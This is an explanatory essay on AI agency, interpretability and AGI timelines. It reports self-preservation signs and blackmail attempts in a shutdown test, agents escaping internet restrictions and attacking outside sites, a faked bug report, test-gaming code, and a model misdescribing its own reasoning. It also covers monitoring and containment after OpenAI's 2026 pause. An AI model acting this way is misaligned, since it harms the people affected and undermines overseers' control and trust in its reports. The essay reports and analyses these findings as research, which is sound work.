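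This is a good reply to Thornley, but it applies only to an agent that can foresee such offers and bind itself to a deal. Developers might be able to train an agent not to do so. Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being switched off.

The best reply to Shah relies on how models are trained, not on theorems. Companies reward models for results, such as code that passes its tests, and they vary the obstacles. A model that finds a new route to the result whenever the old one is blocked must be choosing its actions partly by what they lead to. Toner's description of persistent models fits this well. Shah accepted that people might build goal-directed systems because they want things done, so he and his critics disagree less about whether to expect such systems than about whether mathematics guarantees them.

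Such goals can still be limited to the task. In 2017, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a machine told to fill a cauldron, which floods the room because extra water makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. In a 2023 forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one contributor pointed out that ChatGPT didn't behave like this. When people asked it for something in plain English, it usually understood what they meant and did no more. Another suggested that it had learned this common sense by imitating human language. A third answered that none of this would matter if somebody trained a more single-minded planner. That argument has become stronger since then, because developers have added a lot of training for results on top of the imitation.

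To do a hard task well, a system therefore seems to need to make some choices about how to reach a goal, at least while it is working on the task. Neither the theorems nor the behaviour of current models shows that it also needs a lasting goal of its own.

### How the predictions of 2011 and 2012 turned out

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". He looked largely right for about two years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when the most general AI systems mostly answered questions and people decided what to do with the answers. He was also right that understanding a request would not be the main obstacle, although Yudkowsky had listed this ability among those nobody knew how to build.

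He wrongly expected people to wait until they were very confident that a planner was safe before letting it act. Within months of ChatGPT's release, hobbyists were running language models in loops and OpenAI was connecting ChatGPT to outside services. By 2025, OpenAI and its competitors were selling agents that used web browsers and wrote software. Tallinn correctly predicted pressure to remove the person from the loop, but he imagined rivals racing to sabotage each other, whereas most of the pressure came from customers who wanted work done.

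One participant in the 2023 discussion credited Karnofsky with anticipating the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because companies were turning their models into agents as fast as they could. That judgement has held up, as has Yudkowsky's more cautious claim that it was not obvious that people would or should build AGI as a tool.

### The pause of September 2026

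A developer can also take away a model's access to tools. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped the run and then, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a trained model. The wording seems to have left OpenAI free to run the same models if they only answered questions, which would make them tools rather than agents during the pause.

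The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) links the decision to different incidents, from the summer, and describes it as the company's second halt in three months. The earlier halt was narrower. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

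OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models on 1 October, 11 days after its September pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The word "internal" suggests that the pause mainly affected OpenAI's own research and customers kept the agents they already had. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October, three weeks after training restarted.

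OpenAI does not appear to have estimated how much money the pause cost. It lost 11 days of work on its best models and gave up on training the model involved in the incident. Days later, it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

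The safeguards are a continuing burden. OpenAI had already written in August that higher security standards for its research had brought "great cost and delays". Its new monitoring needs about a fifth more computing power, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). With a fixed number of chips, that would reduce the amount of training OpenAI could do by about 17%, since 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83.

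OpenAI has restarted training, and its most advanced models now train without access to the live internet, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). They practise on a large stored collection of web pages and in simulated online environments. This partially tests Gwern's technical argument. If these models are as good as their predecessors, an AI can learn to act without interacting with anything outside the laboratory, but if they perform worse, companies will have a reason to reconnect them.

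Isolation is also hard to carry out. An OpenAI security engineer, whom InfoCom quotes anonymously, said that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that cutting data centres off completely would practically mean relocating the research teams into them. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

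So turning a tool into an agent is a choice, and OpenAI showed that a company can reverse it within days. But OpenAI restored the tools after less than two weeks. It spent that time making agents easier to contain and gave no sign that it meant to replace them with systems that only answer questions. Toner told WBOI that the leading companies are racing each other, which makes it hard to trust any of them to be careful with a competitor close behind. A rule that applied to all of them would remove some of that pressure, though customers would still prefer to have the work done for them.

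Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In late November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones, and neither company had announced a general halt. A model kept inside a laboratory could still run commands there, so this restriction would not make it a tool.

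## How far current AI systems resemble human minds

Developers deliberately made language models pursue goals because customers wanted work done. They did not try to copy how the human mind is built or its full range of abilities, and they chose only part of the character their models display. Researchers therefore have to examine the models' internals and test them to find out how humanlike their structure, abilities and character are.

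### How a model adds two numbers

Individual parts of a neural network are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, by building a substitute that behaves approximately like it. The substitute has 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others as the substitute produced an answer, then changed the same signals in the original model to see whether its answer changed as expected.

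Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas become active before it answers, although the question doesn't mention Texas. When researchers replaced these features with features for California, Haiku answered Sacramento.

People learn at school to add 36 and 59 from the right. Six and nine make 15, so they write 5 and carry 1, and then three, five and the carried one make 9. Haiku instead follows two paths at once:

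- A rough path adds something near 36 to something near 60 and arrives at a total of about 92.
- An exact path registers only that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a memorised table gives 5 as the last digit of the sum.

Haiku reached 95 by combining an estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 5, without carrying a 1. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever adjustments reduced its errors, and nothing in training required the two to match.

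Goodfire, an AI research company, describes a similar method, in which a model finds several remainders of a sum in parallel and then combines them. To add 6 and 8, it finds the remainders after dividing the sum by 2, 5 and 10.

Haiku's method of adding is better evidence of an alien mind than its false explanation, since people also invent accounts of how they reached a decision. But Haiku has also memorised the one-digit addition table, as many people have. Lindsey and colleagues could satisfactorily explain the model's behaviour on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their example shows that a model can reach the same answer as a person by a different method, but not how often this happens.

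### Signs of a shared workspace

Other evidence suggests that current AI systems resemble human minds in how they are built. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that mostly run in isolation, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared space that all of them can access. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a reader doesn't notice the circuits that adjust their posture but can describe and change a deliberate plan about where to go shopping.

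Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and after each layer it holds a long list of numbers, *h*, for every token. The researchers measured how a slight change to this list at layer *ℓ* would alter the list at the final layer, for the same token and later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

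*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*)

*J* is a Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each input. Multiplying a list of numbers from a middle layer by *J*, then applying the model's usual last step for scoring words, ranks the words that the model is disposed to use now or later. Averaging *J* across prompts removes links that exist only in one prompt and leaves the concepts that the model is generally disposed to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens.

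Researchers used the lens on a question asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" ranked highly in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

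A test with a Spanish passage separates this kind of reasoning from routine processing. When researchers replaced the model's lens pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo, not Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, the heaviest suppression of the ten strongest lens patterns at each token brought performance on multi-step reasoning close to zero but hardly affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions or judge whether a text was positive.

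Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the structure that the theory predicts:

| Prediction | What they found | How it differs from the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | About 25 word patterns active at once, with less than 10% of the variation in the signals; only about six words from a list of unrelated ones | People can usually hold three or four items in mind |
| Wide broadcast | In the middle layers, the next layer amplifies these patterns about ten times as much as random ones | Signals run forward through the layers, with no loops back |
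| Sudden entry | A blend of two country names stays a blend in early layers, then settles on one country about 38% of the way through | It is unclear how far contents compete for entry |
| Separate specialised processes | Not shown | The theory gives them a central place |

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In their part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they call the finding a landmark but say that Claude lacks a body, activity that continues by itself between inputs, and lasting memory of events, since a conversation doesn't change its connections.

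Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study AI consciousness, accept that some of the model's internal representations are specially available for reports and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form one workspace. For example, those used in arithmetic and those used in creative writing might become available through different mechanisms. The lens picks out patterns by their influence on later words, so it would tend to find influential patterns even if they had little else in common.

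Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of shared machinery. When they switched off the 1% of attention heads (the parts that copy information between tokens) that best relayed these patterns, the rate at which the model could report a concept they had planted in it fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads did not reduce the rate. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because each head might relay only a fragment of the supposed workspace.

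Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are not unique to Claude. He takes no firm view on the comparison with consciousness and explains the results without it. When a model reads the name Michael Jordan, the text could go on to his sport or his city, so the model looks up both. Many later calculations might need "basketball", so it is efficient to store the concept in one standard form that all of them can use, much as programmers agree on a common data format. If Nanda is right, brains and language models share this feature because they face the same problem, and the shared feature would be no reason to expect the models to have other human features.

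None of these experiments shows whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has them. Dehaene and Naccache think the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, but Butlin and his co-authors remain very uncertain about this.

### How much of the human range they cover

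*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test for AGI is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to go together in people. The paper divides intelligence into ten abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory and vision, and each counts for 10% of the score.

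GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A person with these scores could pass a university exam but not remember it the next day. Dehaene and Naccache pointed out this missing ability. The network stays the same however long a conversation lasts.

A total score across ten abilities can hide such a gap, because a system with perfect marks on the other nine would score 90% and still be unable to learn a new job by doing it. The equal weighting is also a choice, since the theory doesn't imply that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so its score is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

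The more serious weakness for the dispute over tools is that the test measures only abilities that people have. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any person, but it would score close to zero because it can't read, write or hold a conversation. The score is a reasonable measure of how much of the range of human abilities a system covers, but not of how much the system could change the world.

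ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can learn something new. It uses unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. A harness is the software around a model that describes the state of the game to it, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can see. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models because it gives every model the same help.

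Because the model was the same, the 37-point gap came from the surrounding software. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with a rival, while the higher one is more relevant to what a company could do with Astra, because a company can use the better software too. Context management also partly replaces the memory a human player uses to recall which moves failed. This suggests that engineers can sometimes make up for a missing human ability with fairly ordinary software, without giving the model a more humanlike memory.

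The result also makes "range of competence" harder to define, because the term could apply to the model alone or to the whole system. The model alone was still well short of people at these games, while the whole system had nearly caught up with them within six months of the benchmark's release. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI.

### Motives and the character a model plays

Drexler suggested in 2023 that a language model has no goals of its own but can play a character who does. On this view, pretraining teaches the network to play many characters, and later training selects one, the helpful assistant. The best way to predict an assistant's behaviour would be to ask what such a character would do.

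Several findings by Gurnee and colleagues fit this idea. The pretrained network already has the workspace-like patterns, but they aren't tied to any one point of view. After the network is trained as an assistant, the assistant's own reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appear in the lens while the model is still reading the user's message. When the assistant plays someone else, the lens shows the word "fictional".

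Some of these reactions look very human. When the model is told to ignore a concept, it represents that concept more than if nobody had mentioned it, as people do when they try not to think of a white bear. When the model failed to suppress a thought, the lens showed the word "damn".

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 a well-known test in which an AI with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. As the model read the messages, the lens showed "leverage", "survival" and "preservation", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "scenario", and it attempted blackmail in 13 of another 180 runs.

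This looks like a drive for self-preservation, which Yudkowsky had thought an AI need not have. The words alone don't show that the model wants to survive, because a reader of a thriller also thinks of survival when a character is in danger. The blackmail is stronger evidence because the model acted. But it was doing what a character in such a story might do, and in most of the altered runs it still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Whether the drive belongs to the model or to a character it plays may not matter to a company that has given the model access to its email.

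Another experiment suggests that the model describes itself much as it describes other people. When asked about its stream of consciousness, it normally writes in the language of experience. When the strongest lens patterns were suppressed in some of the middle layers, its writing became more detached and mechanical. Its description of a person waiting by the phone for bad news changed in the same way. This would be expected if the model treats "the assistant" as another character to write about, but it doesn't rule out that the model's descriptions of itself are also true.

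Gurnee and colleagues then changed how Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved by training only what it said about its behavior. They interrupted it in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. In a later test without interruptions, the model had to report on a search for software bugs in which an agent had found none and faked one. Its average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fake as real. Suppressing the patterns that the training had added raised it back to 0.22.

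The character view should work best where the training text contains plenty of people in similar situations, and less well for habits that a model picks up from being rewarded for results. For example, no familiar human character fully explains why a coding agent writes programs that satisfy the visible tests and do nothing else, though a student cramming for an exam comes close. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass the workspace, as writing in Spanish did, and the lens would then not reveal it.

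### Predicting people and working like them

Centaur is a more direct attempt to make a model behave like a person. Binz and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They took Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments, all written out in words. For instance, a participant might choose repeatedly between two slot machines and learn from the winnings which one pays better.

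Centaur then predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did in nearly every experiment. It still predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task. Its internal signals also matched scans of people's brains more closely than before the extra training.

Critics object that Centaur's good predictions don't make it a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues showed that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven. A theory of human memory has to explain why people forget the eighth or ninth digit. Centaur learned what people chose in the 160 experiments it was trained on without acquiring the limits that shaped those choices. It may still be useful for trying out an experiment before recruiting volunteers,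 if the experiment resembles those 160.

Centaur's memory and Haiku's addition both show that training on human output doesn't produce a copy of the human process. Haiku's training text must have explained the school method of addition many times, and Haiku learned to recite it. But training didn't require Haiku to calculate that way, so it developed a method suited to a network that does many calculations in parallel. Training on human text seems to make a model's manner and apparent motives more humanlike than its methods, probably because manner and motives show in the text it learns to predict.

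Training on human output doesn't show that a capable system needs a humanlike mind. Developers use human text because it is abundant and covers nearly every subject. A model that learns chemistry from this text also learns how people boast and hold grudges, but that doesn't mean learning those behaviors helps it with chemistry. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from measured structures instead of human text, and no one has had reason to look for a personality like an AI assistant's in it.

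The workspace is the best candidate for a humanlike feature that capable systems need, since removing it damages multi-step reasoning and nobody designed it. Models may have learned it from text by people whose thinking is organised that way, or, as Nanda suggests, it may be a good solution for any system that has to use one intermediate result in many different calculations. A network that had learned to reason flexibly without any human text would help to decide between these explanations. If it also developed a workspace, this feature of human minds would look close to a requirement for flexible reasoning. That requirement would concern how information moves through a system, so a system could meet it without having any human desires.

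## Which milestones a forecaster should watch

If a system can be powerful without being much like a person, a forecast of humanlike AI may miss the arrival of transformative AI. Published dates for human-level AI and similar milestones range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

Some forecasters don't say what event they mean. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction fairly (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The same month, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of them thought such a system already existed.

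### What the forecasts date

Other forecasters define their event in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest dates for AGI. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI venues. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines the survey's two milestones, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of a newer round. The website Metaculus pools its users' predictions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the personal forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*. OpenAI has set itself a date for an automated AI researcher.

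| Event | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 | If it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| The same | Its superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 | The same (80% likely) |
| High-level machine intelligence: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
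| Full automation of labour: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | 2098 | The same |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus | July 2026 | August 2028 | One system passes all the tests |
| First "general" AI | Metaculus | July 2026 | October 2032 | One system passes all the tests, including a robotic one |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Unclear whether it allowed for deliberate slowdowns |
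| Automated coder | Lifland | April 2026 | Mid-2030 | The same |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | September 2026 | March 2028 | A company target, not a median |

The Institute's definition also requires the system to outperform humans on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panel is forecasting the year when more than half its members agree that AGI exists, rather than the year AGI arrives. A footnote describes the event differently, as a system exceeding *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

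The 2050 median is easy to misread because it is conditional on the event happening this century, and so leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. For someone with exactly the median expert's views, the overall probability would reach 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional probability reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the unconditional median would fall between those years.

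Metaculus's weaker question requires a system to pass a conversation test, solve pronoun puzzles and school mathematics problems, and play a video game. The stronger one requires it to pass a longer conversation test, answer exam questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that because robotics lags behind other AI, a system might do scientific research long before it could build the car. It also argues that a system could pass all the stronger question's tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because none of them requires it to pursue a project over a long period.

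An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In a later update, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible, which excludes delays caused by governments. Its forecast dates had become slightly earlier.

Metaculus and the Institute both ask about a single system, so Drexler's collection of services could do all the same work and still not qualify. AI Impacts asks what "machines" can do, so a large enough collection would count.

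### Every task and every occupation

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers about human-level AI. It asked some when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

These dates are hard to reconcile. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks, such as examining patients, operating and talking to families. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also replace the surgeon, so the second event should come no later than the first. Both questions asked about what would be feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap. Each researcher answered only one of the questions, so none of them had to make the two answers consistent.

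The order of the questions may have contributed to the gap between the two groups' answers. Researchers in the occupation group first considered particular jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which could have made them think of hard cases. The wording may also have led researchers asked about "every task" to picture a large set of programs, and those asked about "every occupation" to picture a replacement for a person. If so, the survey answers would reflect the disagreement over tools and humanlike agents, but AI Impacts did not test this.

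The newer survey shows the same pattern. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 researchers, and the dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, 56 years apart. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Only about a tenth of invited researchers responded, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

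These distant dates also depend partly on statistical choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement.

Later writers can add to the confusion by changing a milestone's definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the same gap but describes the earlier milestone as machines that can work in most professions as well as a typical human. That is far easier to reach than the original milestone, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

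The public's expectations also depend on the milestone. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Both expectations could be right, because one discovery may need only a narrow ability, while even an ordinary job mixes many kinds of work.

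### Karnofsky's milestone

In a 2021 blog series on forecasting transformative AI, Karnofsky proposed a milestone that avoids the argument over AGI. He estimated when AI would be able to automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He called such AI PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It could be narrower than AGI, and would not need to be good at running a restaurant or comforting a friend.

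Karnofsky chose science because it affects everything else. The number of people working on new ideas limits how fast they arrive, but a company could run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allowed. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

Yudkowsky's self-improving agent and Drexler's services could both reach this milestone, so people on either side of the dispute can forecast it. But it could come too late to serve as a warning. If programs did 95% of the work of developing drugs and people did the rest, medicine might be changing very quickly before the milestone was reached. The milestone could also miss a transformation that came through ordinary office work rather than science.

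AI use in science is uneven. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to ask ChatGPT to check or revise an answer. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, and their data excludes specialised systems such as AlphaFold.

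The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how large AI's effects would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity, a "technology of the century", is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or 35% for effects at least comparable to agriculture's. Their median answers about AGI imply only a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039, because they gave it an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039.

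The two results aren't strictly comparable, since a few very high answers can raise an average without moving a median. Still, they suggest that some experts expect AI to transform society before it meets the Institute's definition of AGI.

### The brain as a yardstick

Karnofsky's dates drew on a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when somebody could afford it. Nobody had trained one, so she based the computation estimate on comparisons with biology.

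She took the brain to do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived for roughly a billion seconds by the early thirties, so becoming a competent adult takes about this many operations:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴

At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that nervous systems had done about 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. Her other estimates fell between the two. For three of them, she assumed a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain and is trained with 2020 methods. These three differed in how long the network had to act before it got feedback on whether it had succeeded, since training with slower feedback requires more computation. Another estimate used the size of the human genome.

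Cotra gave each estimate a weight and projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The date depends heavily on which estimate is used. If the computation a developer could afford doubled every year, going from 10²⁴ operations to 10⁴¹ would take more than 56 years.

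Her calculation assumes that the computation in brains is a useful guide to how much an AI needs, even if the AI isn't built like a brain. Yudkowsky attacked this assumption in his 2021 essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines". He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive in the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. A machine uses energy differently from a brain, and one with a different design may use computation differently too.

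The amount of computation a problem takes depends heavily on the method. Cotra assumed algorithms would improve at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky thought a new kind of design could change the requirement by an amount nobody could predict. He also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow.

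Karnofsky replied that he found Cotra's estimate most useful as a loose upper limit. If existing methods would work with enough computation, AI should arrive by the time that much is affordable, and a better design would only bring the date forward. This is a reasonable defence of the estimate as a limit, but not of any particular median. The argument also depends on existing methods being good enough at that scale, which we can't establish from the brain's computation.

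Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is some 20 times the estimated computation a human brain performs while growing up, which was the smallest of Cotra's yardsticks, yet GPT-4 was not transformative. Cotra had given that yardstick little weight. Forecasters can now measure AI systems that do some of the work in question, and AI Futures Project bases its forecast dates on such measurements rather than on comparisons with the brain.

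### What to watch under each picture

If transformative AI has to be a humanlike agent, forecasters should watch for breadth and autonomy together. Neither the psychological test of ten abilities nor METR's time horizons measures both. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) covers an unusually wide range of work, with experienced workers judging AI answers on 11,536 tasks from a database of American occupations. But it leaves out tasks with little estimated potential for automation and caps each answer at 700 words, so an AI could do very well on it and still be unable to run a project for a month.

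A stronger sign would be one system that takes over a variety of unfamiliar jobs, learns each one on the job, and works for weeks without help, recovering from its own mistakes. Forecasters have underestimated progress towards this kind of autonomy. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answers were between 3 and 3.5 hours, but before the survey closed, METR had already reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

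Other forecasts have missed too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to doubt the later dates in the table, though 18 months of benchmarks are weak evidence of whether progress will continue until 2050.

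If software systems are enough for transformative AI, research output per unit of human labour matters more. AI Futures Project now relies mainly on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's programmers. Its simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

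The result depends heavily on the starting uplift, which nobody knows well. The same calculation gives about 33 months with an uplift of 1.2 and about 13 months with an uplift of 4, the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey. Staff answers are poor evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees had put their own speedup as high as 12 times, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR, which published its findings in November 2026 after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

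METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI software is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't properly check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR's index also favours tasks that are easy to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made checking harder and noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

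OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures human involvement more closely. Between March and October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46%. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, six people with agents produce at least as much as ten without them, an uplift of about 1.7 times. That is much closer to METR's estimate than to the claims of a 12-times uplift.

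A large increase in output per researcher would still have to last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and superforecasters gave 8%. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

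If transformative AI consists of many narrow systems, the first clear signs should appear in particular industries, perhaps while AGI is still far off. In medicine, a forecaster could count the new treatments that pass human trials each year rather than the compounds that programs propose. In chip design, the useful measures would be the time and labour each new chip takes. In software, they would include the number of working products that reach users, but not the number of lines of code, which is easy to inflate.

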